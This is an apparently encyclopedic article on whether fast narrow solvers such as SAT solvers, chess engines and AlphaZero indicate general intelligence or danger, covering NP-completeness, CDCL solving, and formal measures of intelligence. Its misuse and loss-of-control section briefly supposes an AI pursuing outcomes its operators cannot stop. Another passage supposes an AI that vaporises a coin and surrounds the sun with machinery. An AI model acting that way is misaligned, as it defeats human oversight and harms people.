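# Whether fast narrow problem-solving indicates general intelligence or dangerous capability

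## What do narrow, general, agentic and dangerous mean?

Some computer programs solve one class of hard problem far faster than any person can. The best-known example is chess, where IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997. Other programs check circuits for errors, predict the shapes of proteins or find short routes through tens of thousands of places. People have long disagreed about how much they can infer from such speed about a program's intelligence or the harm it could do, and much of the disagreement arises because they use the same words in different senses.

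Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov at chess but had no powers outside it. A commenter in *What would defuse unfriendly AI?*, a 2011 discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Kasparov could have won easily by taking a sledgehammer to the processor, and that Deep Blue could have done nothing about it.

The forum user who opened that discussion, asr (2011), asked which advances in computer science might reduce the threat from "unfriendly" AI, roughly a generally intelligent machine whose goals conflict with human ones. The first candidate was a logic problem called Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. asr asked whether it would help to prove that SAT has no efficient algorithm, or to find a practical one. The other candidates included good automatic theorem provers, decent machine translation and tools for proving that a program is secure. asr also asked whether any of these advances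 would itself be dangerous, and noted that efficient algorithms for problems like SAT would make nearly all modern cryptography irrelevant, so the same invention was being considered as both a remedy and a hazard. One commenter saw no use in any of the proposals except the security tools. Another said that even an AI with a limited set of abilities could threaten humanity's survival.

### Search problems and solvers

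A search problem is to find an object that passes a known test, such as a proof that a checker accepts, a plan that reaches its destination, or a key that decrypts a message. A solver is a program that takes instances of one problem class and returns solutions.

Checking a solution can take far less computation than finding one. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a computer need only check 44,850 pairs. Without the list, no known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. Whether the two are the same is an open question. "Quickly" means that the number of steps stays below some fixed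 power of the input's length. asr's hypothetical SAT algorithm ran in "quartic" time, the fourth power, so an input of length 100 would take on the order of 100 million steps. Trying every combination of 100 true/false values takes more than 10³⁰.

SAT asks for true/false values that make a logical formula true. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a survey of the field, has a small example with three variables:

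(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)

The formula is true when x₁ and x₂ are true and x₃ is false. Every bracket must contain at least one true entry. That entry is x₂ in every bracket except "not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃", where it is "not x₃". Four of the eight possible assignments make the formula true.

The variables can stand for whether Ann, Ben and Carla come to a meeting. The brackets then mean that somebody comes, that the three do not all come, that Ann comes only if Ben does, and that Ben or Carla comes. This turns a question about a guest list into a question about a formula, and the answer "true, true, false" means that Ann and Ben come but Carla does not. Computer scientists call this a reduction, which means rewriting an instance of one problem as an instance of another so that solving the new instance solves the old one.

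Cook (1971) proved in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* that every problem in NP can be translated into such a formula. In outline, a problem in NP has a quick test for proposed solutions, which a simple computer can run in a limited number of steps. Cook's construction assigns a true/false variable to each elementary fact about the run, such as which symbol is in a given square of memory at a given step, what state the machine is in, and which square it is reading. The brackets of the formula require that each square holds exactly one symbol at a time, the run begins with the right input, each step follows from the one before, and the machine ends by accepting. Any assignment that satisfies the formula therefore describes a successful test of some solution, and the solution can be read off from it. The formula is longer than the original problem, but its length grows no faster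 than a fixed power of the problem's length.

A problem is NP-complete if it lies in NP and every other NP problem translates into it quickly. SAT was the first known example, and Leonid Levin reached the same result independently. In 1972 Richard Karp added Clique (the Facebook problem), three-colouring maps and the travelling salesman problem. Fortnow estimates that tens to hundreds of thousands of NP-complete problems are known.

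This gives SAT solvers an odd shape. What they accept is extremely narrow. In the standard input format, which dates from a 1993 competition, the formula above is a header followed by four lines of numbers:

1 2 3 0
-1 -2 -3 0
-1 2 0
2 3 0

Each number names a variable, a minus sign means "not", and a zero ends the bracket. A photograph or an English sentence is invalid input. Yet engineers and mathematicians have translated problems in hardware verification, planning and software dependencies, as well as long-open questions in combinatorics, into this format. Somebody has to write each translation, and *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* warns that translating a problem can increase its size to the square or cube of the original, or worse. Cook's theorem guarantees a quick translation but not a quick solution, so a solver may still fail to answer in a reasonable time.

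A chess engine is narrow because it only takes a chess position and returns a move, and almost no other problem can be usefully translated into chess positions. In principle, games like chess can encode many other hard problems if the board can grow without limit, but an engine for the standard 64-square board has no room for them. Chess does not translate neatly into SAT either. A move is winning if, for every reply, the player has a further move that still wins against every next reply, and so on until mate. Fortnow notes in his survey that because of this alternation, even a proof that P equals NP would not necessarily yield a perfect chess program.

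### Narrow systems and general intelligence

A narrow system performs well only on a fixed class of problems chosen by its builders. Deep Blue is the standard example. The definition sets no limit on how large that class can be, and published classifications differ even on famous programs. In a scheme summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues give protein structure prediction as a narrow capability, citing DeepMind's AlphaFold work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists a later version, AlphaFold 3, under general-purpose AI, on the grounds that people can adapt such models to many tasks in biology.

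*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) proposes classifying systems by who does the adapting when circumstances change, rather than by how many tasks they can do. If people must do it, the system is narrow, however capable it is. This criterion sensibly classifies SAT solvers as narrow, since their wide use depends on people (or other programs) recognising that a scheduling problem, for example, can be expressed as a SAT problem and writing the formula. But it also makes today's large AI models mostly narrow, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats language models as standard cases of general-purpose AI. Anyone who calls a system narrow therefore has to say whether they mean the range of tasks it can do or the amount of human help it needs to do them.

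General intelligence is the ability to perform well, or learn to, across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, as measured by the test batteries psychologists give to people. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to this human standard. For them, a system is generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different settings. They argue that there are very many possible goals and settings, with no neutral way to weight them, and that judging a driverless car by how well it plays chess may be as unfair as a dolphin judging people by how well they cope in the sea. On their view, every intelligence is narrow in some respects and general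 in others, and no single scale runs from chess computers through humans to something beyond.

This disagreement affects how to interpret a fast solver's results. If abilities line up on one scale, a superhuman result in any domain is at least some evidence of a high position on that scale. If they do not, the result may be no evidence of ability in other domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude this about success on any single type of task. They also conclude that a bizarre failure at one task does not prove a lack of general intelligence.

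### Agents

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions over time to bring about an outcome. Older definitions are broader. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook counted anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Two years later, Franklin and Graesser required an agent to act over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in ways that affect what it will sense later.

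Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven such definitions and drew out four properties, each of which they grade from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the power to affect an environment, with more weight for the physical world than for a simulation. Goal complexity rises as a system has to break its aim into subgoals and balance them, and generality is the breadth of tasks it can handle. They then graded four systems, by now old ones:

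| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The grades are the two authors' judgements, not measurements. The car gets a lower grade than the chatbot for generality but higher grades for everything else. AlphaGo plays Go better than people do, but it gets the lowest grades in the table for efficacy, because it acts only on a Go board, and for generality, because it can only play Go. The table has no column for speed or playing strength.

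Deep Blue was also a similarly confined agent. Throughout a game, it took in Kasparov's moves and chose replies to try to win. It could neither observe nor affect the sledgehammer. A SAT solver is less clearly an agent, since it receives one formula, returns one answer and stops.

### Misuse and loss of control

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm if used or directed badly. The harm can come from misuse or from loss of control. In misuse, people use a system for harmful ends, and the system may work exactly as designed. In loss of control, the system itself pursues an outcome that its operators do not want and cannot readily stop.

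The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions that must all hold for loss of control: the system is capable enough to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use its capabilities that way, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. A chess computer connected to nothing meets none of these conditions. The two kinds of harm can overlap, because somebody might deliberately build or instruct a system to escape control. The report's definition covers only general-purpose systems, so it is not evidence that narrow systems are safe from this failure.

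The 2011 discussion shows how easily these ideas get confused. The commenter who thought a limited AI could threaten humanity's survival stipulated that it would never improve itself and would have only some superhuman abilities. Using the example of Syria, where people were then protesting against the government, the commenter argued that the regime could crush all opposition if it had a machine that could watch a few million cameras and steer thousands of drones. This is a case of misuse. The commenter also called the machine an "AGI", so the example no longer supported the claim about limited systems. Another participant doubted the example because the protesters were out in the open, where ordinary secret police could watch them well enough, and what restrained the regime was uncertainty over whether soldiers would obey an order to shoot. The objection is fair about the cameras but weaker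 about the drones, since they might remove the need for soldiers.

### Three inferences from speed

The commenter who mentioned the sledgehammer suggested comparing "optimisation processes" by their strength, their speed and the breadth of the domain in which they work. The term covers anything whose behaviour makes most sense in terms of a goal. On this account, evolution is more powerful than animal intelligence but far slower. A record time on one kind of problem therefore doesn't establish strength or breadth, and three inferences that people often draw together have to be judged separately.

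One inference is that a program that does in seconds what takes experts years must be intelligent, and therefore good at many other things. We can test this by measuring how well the program does on tasks its builders did not prepare it for, or by proving that those tasks can be translated into the one it is good at. The inference is harder to dismiss for a SAT solver than for a chess program, because every problem in NP has been proven to be translatable into SAT. It is still unclear how much of what people mean by intelligence consists of problems in NP, and who would write the translations.

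To judge whether a program is agentic, we need to know what it observes, what it can act on, and whether it keeps choosing actions after giving an answer. We can't learn any of this by timing it. A SAT solver that takes a second and one that takes a century accept the same formulas and return the same kind of answer. A faster solver might still be a useful component of an agent, or training for speed might produce an agent as a side effect, but judging those possibilities requires evidence about how developers build and use such programs.

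Evidence of danger has to address what the answers can be used for, who gets them, and what other obstacles stand between an answer and a disaster. The clearest example is asr's remark about cryptography. Finding the key to an encrypted message is a search problem, because a known test can check whether a key is correct, so a practical algorithm for SAT would let whoever ran it find most such keys. An equally large speedup in chess programs would be less dangerous, because it would only help their owners win at chess.

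## What makes a specialised solver fast?

Raw computing power explains little of a SAT solver's speed. A computer that checked a billion assignments every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all for a formula with 100 variables, yet solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. Better hardware has helped, but when researchers compared 20-year-old solvers on new computers with new solvers on 20-year-old computers, they found that better algorithms mattered more. Good algorithms rule out vast numbers of assignments without checking them, but only when the problem has the right kind of structure.

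### How a SAT solver learns from a dead end

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, which dates from the mid-1990s. A clause is one bracket of the formula. The solver repeats a short cycle:

1. **Decide.** Pick a variable that has no value yet and guess true or false. Many solvers prefer variables that played a part in recent conflicts.
2. **Propagate.** Look for clauses in which every entry but one is already false. The remaining entry has to be true, so set it, and keep going, since each new value may force others.
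3. **Meet a conflict.** If every entry in some clause is now false, the guesses can't all be right. Work out which of them caused the trouble.
4. **Learn.** Add a new clause that forbids that combination of guesses.
5. **Jump back.** Undo guesses as far as the point where the new clause forces a value, and carry on from there.

The solver stops when it finds a solution, meaning that every variable has a value and no clause is violated. It also stops if it reaches a conflict with no guesses left to undo, which proves that no solution exists.

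Take this formula with four variables:

(not a or b) and (not b or c) and (not a or not c or d) and (not b or not d)

Suppose the solver guesses that a is true. The first clause then forces b to be true, and the second forces c. Because a and c are both true, the third clause forces d. But the fourth clause forbids b and d from both being true, so the solver has reached a conflict.

To find the cause, the solver works backwards using a rule called resolution. If one clause contains x and another contains "not x", the two together imply a clause made of all their other entries. The solver starts from the violated clause, "not b or not d", and combines it with the third clause, which had forced d, to get "not a or not b or not c". Combining that with the second clause, which had forced c, gives "not a or not b", and combining the result with the first clause leaves "not a". The solver adds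 this to the formula, jumps back to the beginning and sets a to false. Four variables have 16 possible assignments and a is true in eight of them, so one failed attempt has ruled out eight. If the solver now guesses that b is true, the remaining clauses force c to be true and d to be false, and it has a solution.

The older DPLL method (named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland) also guesses, propagates and backs up, but it keeps no record of why it failed. In this example that makes no difference, because DPLL would switch a to false as well. But if DPLL had already guessed values for 20 unrelated variables before it got to a, it could run into the same dead end under every combination of those values, about a million times. A CDCL solver would run into it once, because the clause "not a" doesn't depend on the other guesses.

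Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, compared CDCL and DPLL on 766 hardware circuits. For each circuit, they generated up to 100 formulas of increasing length to test whether the circuit could first go wrong at step 1, step 2 and so on. With CDCL, the solving time grew roughly in proportion to the formula's length for 333 circuits and exponentially for 148. With DPLL, the figures were 169 and 236. Most of the other circuits fell in between.

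On some problems the gap is provably exponential. One example is a family of formulas stating that a finite ordering has no smallest element. *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) proves that a CDCL solver with a standard rule for choosing variables refutes them in polynomial time, whereas DPLL needs exponential time even with the best possible guesses.

### Why pigeonholes can be harder than microchips

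If 21 pigeons have to fit into 20 holes, at least two must share. As a SAT formula, the claim that each pigeon can have its own hole takes 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and 4,221 clauses. This is tiny by industrial standards, and a person can see by counting that the claim is false. But a CDCL solver has no way to count, and its running time on such formulas grows exponentially with the number of holes.

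A CDCL solver derives every clause it learns by resolution, so its record of a failed search amounts to a resolution proof that no solution exists. As Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) explain in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, the solver therefore can't finish in less time than it would take to write down the shortest such proof. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof for the pigeonhole formulas is exponentially long, so a CDCL solver needs exponential time on them however well it guesses.

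Proofs that use stronger rules can be short. Stephen Cook found one in the 1970s that introduces new variables. It removes the last pigeon and the last hole, and moves any other pigeon in that hole to the removed pigeon's hole. This turns a supposed solution for 21 pigeons and 20 holes into one for 20 pigeons and 19 holes. Repeating the step leads to a solution for two pigeons and one hole, which is impossible. *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (Grosof, Zhang and Heule, 2022) gives a shorter version, constructed by hand, whose length is about 2.5 times the cube of the number of holes, or roughly 20,000 steps for 20 holes.

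Giving practical solvers this kind of ability has proved hard. *On Tackling the Limits of Resolution in SAT Solving* (2017) reports limited success with stronger proof rules. Some solvers instead look for the pattern of a pigeonhole problem, but this works only if the formula expresses the problem in a way their builders expected.

### What structure do solvers exploit?

Industrial formulas must have some helpful feature that pigeonhole formulas lack. Researchers have proposed several candidates over the past few decades, but none fully explains the difference.

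One possible explanation for a solver's speed is the backdoor, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the rest of the formula solvable by simplification alone. If a formula with a million variables had a backdoor of 20 variables, a solver would need to try at most about a million combinations. Small backdoors would have to be common to explain much of this speed, but *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) cites evidence that industrial formulas often have large ones, and that backdoor size is only weakly related to solving time. A solver would also have to find a backdoor before it could use it.

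Another possible explanation is community structure, which means that a formula's variables fall into groups and most clauses link variables within the same group. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues, 2016) reports strong community structure in most industrial formulas and almost none in random ones. The explanation is plausible because engineers build chips and programs out of modules, and other researchers had found that formulas with more community structure tend to be easier to solve.

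Mull and colleagues showed that community structure alone doesn't make a formula easy to solve. Their construction adds harmless clauses to any hard formula until every pair of variables appears together in some clause, then combines many copies of the result, each with different variable names. Each copy is a perfect community, but the combined formula is at least as hard as the original. They also proved that random formulas with strong but relatively few communities usually require exponentially long resolution proofs. In the hardware study, Zhang and colleagues found strong community structure both in the circuits that scaled well and in those that scaled badly.

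The newest candidate is the "proofdoor", which Singh and colleagues proposed to describe how a solver can work through a formula piece by piece. They divide a formula with no solution into a sequence of chunks, with a summary after each one. The summary is a set of clauses that follow from all the chunks so far, use only variables that appear again later, and together contradict the rest of the formula. If the summaries stay small, the solver can discard the details of earlier chunks.

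The main example is a check that a + b equals b + a in a computer's floating-point arithmetic. The formula encodes two copies of an adder circuit, with the inputs swapped in one of them, and the condition that their outputs differ. The first chunk covers the comparison of the two inputs' sizes, and its summary is that both copies select the same larger number. The next chunk uses only that fact to show that both copies shift the smaller number by the same amount. Eventually it follows that the outputs must also agree, which contradicts the condition that they differ.

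They proved that a formula with a proofdoor has a resolution proof whose length is at most proportional to

n × 3^(w+s) × k × c

Here n is the number of variables, k is the number of chunks and c is the largest number of clauses in any summary. The number w measures how tangled the connections within a chunk are, and s is the number of clauses from the previous summary that a new one depends on. Since w and s are in the exponent, they have to stay very small. If w and s grow no faster than the logarithm of n, and k and c grow no faster than n, the proof's length stays below a fixed power of n.

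The theorem shows that a short proof exists and that an idealised solver could find it by always guessing well, but not that a real solver will find it. It also doesn't cover formulas that have solutions. The size of the summaries depends on how the formula is divided into chunks. Some natural divisions of a formula about n-bit arithmetic need summaries with at least 2ⁿ clauses, even when another division of the same formula keeps them small. Singh and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every family of formulas, whether short resolution proofs exist, so a complete test for easy problems is impossible.

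Zhang and colleagues, including Ganesh, looked for proofdoors in practice by checking whether a real solver picked up the summaries in the predicted order. Among circuits on which the check finished, the solver followed that order perfectly on 102 of the 133 whose solving time grew in proportion to length, and on 7 of the 18 whose solving time grew exponentially. This supports the theory, but the check ran out of time on 53 of the 71 exponential circuits, so the 18 may not be typical. The researchers also left out the 268 circuits with intermediate growth. Proofdoors are the best explanation so far for one kind of industrial formula.

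In another experiment, they took formulas from the circuits that scaled well and shuffled the order of the clauses and of the entries within them. This doesn't change the underlying problem, but solving time rose by 738% on average. Some of the solver's speed had therefore come from the order in which a translation program happened to write the clauses and entries. Scaling can also vary within a single circuit. For one labelled 6s54, solving time grew in proportion to length when the number of steps was even and exponentially when it was odd.

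### What chess engines have built in

A chess engine also gets its strength from skipping positions it doesn't need to examine. It considers a move, the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on to some depth, where it estimates who is winning. This estimate is called an evaluation. If one reply is good enough to refute a move, the engine drops that move without looking at the other replies, a technique called alpha–beta pruning. Deep Blue's builders designed its evaluation by hand. Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, now uses a small neural network that its developers trained on large numbers of positions.

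An evaluation can be wrong, whereas a learned clause follows logically from the formula. But an evaluation remains useful from one game to the next, while a solver normally has to discard its learned clauses when it gets an unrelated formula.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, relies even more on learning. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a prediction of the final result. To choose a move, the program explores the game tree hundreds of times or more, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. It plays the move it explored most. After each practice game against itself, training adjusts the network to predict both the moves the search preferred and the game's result. The improved network makes later searches better, and those searches provide better examples to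 train on.

AlphaZero started from random play and used no human games. DeepMind reported in 2018 that it beat Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. It made up for the smaller search by choosing better positions to examine.

The same training procedure worked for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, so it is more general than Deep Blue's handmade evaluation. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and gave the program a good deal to start with:

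| | SAT solver | Chess engine | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules** | How true/false values affect a formula | Rules of chess | Rules of whichever game it is learning |
| **Test of success** | Every clause is true | Checkmate or a draw | Win, draw or loss |
| **Available moves** | Set a variable to true or false | Legal chess moves | A fixed list, with 4,672 entries for chess |
| **What guides the search** | Learned clauses and recent conflicts | An evaluation | A network trained by self-play |

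These built-in features are a large part of why the methods work. Exact rules let a program simulate millions of possibilities without acting in the real world. An automatic test of success lets it score each attempt immediately. With a fixed list of moves, it only has to choose among options, not generate them. A lawyer negotiating a contract has none of these advantages. Nobody can list all the possible proposals or simulate the other side exactly, and it may take years to find out whether the contract was good.

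### Open mathematical problems settled by SAT solvers

SAT solvers have also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In the three cases below, a CPU hour is one hour of work by one processor.

| Problem | Answer | Subproblems | CPU hours to solve | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean Pythagorean triples | Impossible from 7,825 onwards | 1,000,000 | About 35,000 | Almost 200 terabytes |
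| Keller's conjecture in seven dimensions | True | 97,333, over three graphs | About 202 | 224 gigabytes for the largest graph |
| Empty hexagon | 30 points | 312,418 | About 17,300 | 180 terabytes |

**Boolean Pythagorean triples.** A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The question was whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for an answer. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825, so the answer is no.

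The translation is simple. Each number gets a variable for its group, and each triple gets two clauses that stop all three numbers from being in the same group. The resulting formula had 6,494 variables and 18,944 clauses, which simplification reduced to 3,745 and 14,672. One program split the problem into a million cases and a CDCL solver worked through them, which let 800 processors finish in about two days.

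Every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Both pairs form a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't go in either group. The hard part is showing that every valid division has this property, and the only proof of that is the computer's enormous case analysis. Heule and colleagues write that, from a human point of view, such proofs are "a giant heap of random information".

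Other researchers rechecked the result with a program they had formally verified, using 2,608 days of processor time. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) notes that the result still depends on the original translation being right. People have to check that the formula expresses the mathematical question.

**Keller's conjecture.** In 1930 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if equal cubes, all facing the same way, fill space without gaps or overlaps, then two of them must share an entire face. Mathematicians later proved this for spaces of up to six dimensions and disproved it for eight or more, which left only seven. They reduced that case to checking whether a certain graph with 279,936 points contains 128 that are all connected to one another, which is a version of the Clique problem. In *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture*, Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues (2019)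 showed that the graph contains no such group. They also ruled one out in two larger graphs so that their result would depend on less of the earlier work.

The researchers' most important contribution was to exploit symmetry. Many arrangements of cubes are the same apart from a rotation or relabelling, so it's wasteful to check them all. The smallest graph took a few CPU years with a general-purpose method for removing such duplicates, but only 43 CPU hours with arguments specific to the problem. One of those arguments used the fact that the conjecture is true in six dimensions. The solver could hardly have found this step, because its formula contained no information about that result.

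**The empty hexagon.** If a plane contains enough points, with no three in a straight line, six of them must form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. Mathematicians had proved this by the late 2000s and knew that 29 points weren't always enough. In *Happy Ending*, Heule and Scheucher (2024) proved that 30 points are always enough.

For each set of three points, Heule and Scheucher's formula uses a variable to record whether the rightmost point is above or below the line through the other two. It doesn't use coordinates. The first version would have taken an estimated 1,000 CPU years to solve. They cut this to about two, partly through a geometric insight. If a triangle through alternate corners of a hexagon is empty, any points inside the hexagon must be near the other three corners. Moving those corners inwards to these points gives a smaller hexagon that is empty, so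 the formula only has to check the one triangle. Heule and Scheucher had this idea when they noticed that the solver was removing some entries as unnecessary, so the solver's behaviour helped them understand the problem.

Better translations have also sped up the proof of a related result, that any 17 points include the corners of a convex hexagon, which may have other points inside it. A dedicated computer search took 1,500 CPU hours to prove this in 2006. Heule and Scheucher's method takes under nine seconds.

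In all three cases, people chose the question, turned it into a finite search, wrote the formula, and found ways to remove duplicate cases or split up the work. The solver then ran a search that no person could have completed. Language models have since proved theorems differently, by writing mathematical arguments themselves.

### Why the speed seldom carries over

In the same projects, some methods transferred poorly even from one SAT problem to another. Heule and colleagues first split up the Pythagorean triples problem with settings that worked well on random formulas, and estimated that the job would take 300,000 CPU hours. Retuning the settings by hand brought this down to 35,000. Heule and Scheucher tried a splitting program that had helped to settle an earlier mathematical problem. On a smaller relative of the hexagon problem, it would have needed about 10,000 CPU hours, ten times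 as many as solving the problem without splitting it. Their own splitting method took 231 CPU hours.

CDCL works in many different fields. Ansótegui and colleagues note that it is the best method for almost all formulas from practical applications, but that it still cannot in practice solve most random formulas, even ones much smaller than the industrial formulas. Solvers therefore tend to specialise in one kind or the other, and SAT competitions have separate tracks for the two.

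A specialised solver is fast because it exploits structure that the problems in one class share. Its advantage shrinks or disappears when that structure is missing. To regain it, somebody has to find something else to exploit and change how problems are translated for the solver, its settings or the solver itself. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI agents have begun to share this work.

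## Does speed on one kind of problem measure intelligence?

Whether a specialised solver's speed is a sign of intelligence depends on how we measure intelligence, which researchers disagree about. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, takes a way of judging the rival measures from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. On this view, a definition of a vague everyday concept can be more or less satisfactory, but not simply true or false. It should stay close to what people mean by the word, and be exact, simple and useful for finding general laws. Chen's example of a bad definition of intelligence is the time it takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but measures something other than intelligence. Solving time on one kind of puzzle might fail for the same reason.

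### Hitting a small target

In *Optimization* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a measure that suits search problems well. It is based on the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one a process achieved. If the fraction is one in eight, the process gets three bits, because 8 is 2³. If it is one in a million, the process gets about 20 bits.

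Suppose a SAT formula has 300 variables and 1,200 clauses, each with three randomly chosen entries. A random assignment has a 1/8 chance of violating a given clause, since all three entries must be false. The probability that it satisfies all 1,200 clauses is therefore (7/8)¹²⁰⁰, or about 2⁻²³¹. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible assignments, so such a formula has about 2⁶⁹ solutions on average. A solver that finds one scores 231 bits, because only about one in 2²³¹ assignments is a solution. Random guessing would take about 3 × 10⁶⁹ attempts.

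A program that tries every assignment also gets 231 bits if it runs long enough. A commenter on *Optimization* objected that, if we ignore time and resources, the best process by this measure is usually an exhaustive search. A participant in another discussion, *Can you make sense of Shane Legg’s objection, then?*, replied that time does matter indirectly, because an exhaustive search won't help an AI that somebody will smash in a year unless it produces something. That is true, but the score then depends on the deadline. A fast solver might get 231 bits and a slow one none if they have a minute, but they might get the same score if they have a week.

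The number of bits is also a poor measure of how hard the problem was. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, a reader called Toby gave the example of writing 10 million identical binary digits. Only two of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Writing 10 million digits that play as a pleasant song is much harder but scores fewer bits, because far more strings qualify. Similarly, a SAT formula with 300 variables and 300 single-entry clauses, one for each variable, has exactly one solution. Finding it scores 300 bits, more than for the random formula, but a solver can do it without guessing.

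Yudkowsky answered that the repeated digits look easy only because people immediately see that a short program would produce them. They would be harder than the song for a searcher that could only submit random strings and learn whether each was right. Yudkowsky therefore treated optimisation as a simple quantity and human "impressiveness" as a more complicated one built out of it, but this means that the bits don't measure how well a solver searches.

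Measures of optimization also depend on what would have happened without the process. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) defines its measure relative to a default probability for each outcome. In the comments, one reader imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. Another reader, commenting on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, pointed out that a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account can achieve more than Einstein without becoming any cleverer.

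The number of bits also doesn't measure danger. Yudkowsky thought the idea of a powerful optimisation process was enough to discuss an AI that could help or harm humanity on a global scale. A commenter replied with the example of an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. This AI can score only about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and surrounds the sun with machinery to make sure the coin is gone. A SAT solver scores 231 bits while changing only some computer memory.

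Yudkowsky measured optimization in these bits, but *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also requires efficiency and breadth. Yudkowsky suggested measuring efficiency by dividing the bits by the resources used, but later admitted that this was "handwaving". Suppose one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing steps and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their ratios are equal, though random guessing would take about a trillion times as long to hit the 80-bit target as the 40-bit one. On breadth, Yudkowsky argued that a good definition shouldn't confine intelligence to a narrow problem such as chess, since in real life it might be creative to snatch the opponent's queen off the board. A SAT solver is efficient on many formulas, but it is broad only to the extent that people can turn other problems into formulas.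 Yudkowsky also gave no rule for combining scores from different domains.

### Adding up all possible environments

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter did propose such a rule. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment here is anything that sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. In the version given in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023), the formula is:

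Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, which the definition limits to at most one. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 1,000 bits has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹.

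Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe an environment that generates random SAT formulas and gives a reward for each solution. An agent that went from earning no reward there to earning the maximum would raise its score by at most 10⁻³⁰¹. A particular random formula counts for even less. With 300 variables and 1,200 clauses, it takes nearly 20,000 bits to write down, because its clauses follow no pattern that a shorter program could use. The score also has no term for how long the agent takes to compute an answer, so speed matters only in environments that have a clock.

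By this measure, a fast narrow solver has almost no intelligence. But the measure isn't obviously right, because the same weights also make most human abilities negligible. An agent that improved its score by a tenth in one 10-bit environment would gain more than an agent that became perfect in 2⁹⁸⁶ environments of 1,000 bits each. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) reports the criticism that the measure gives very high weight to the simplest problems and that the weights don't really measure difficulty. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score from a sample of environments.

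A deeper objection is that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on which instructions the computer has built in, so it is only defined relative to a chosen "reference machine". A fixed-length program can translate programs for one machine into programs for another, so the two versions of K differ by at most a constant. That constant is harmless for many purposes, but here it is in the exponent, so a constant of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰.

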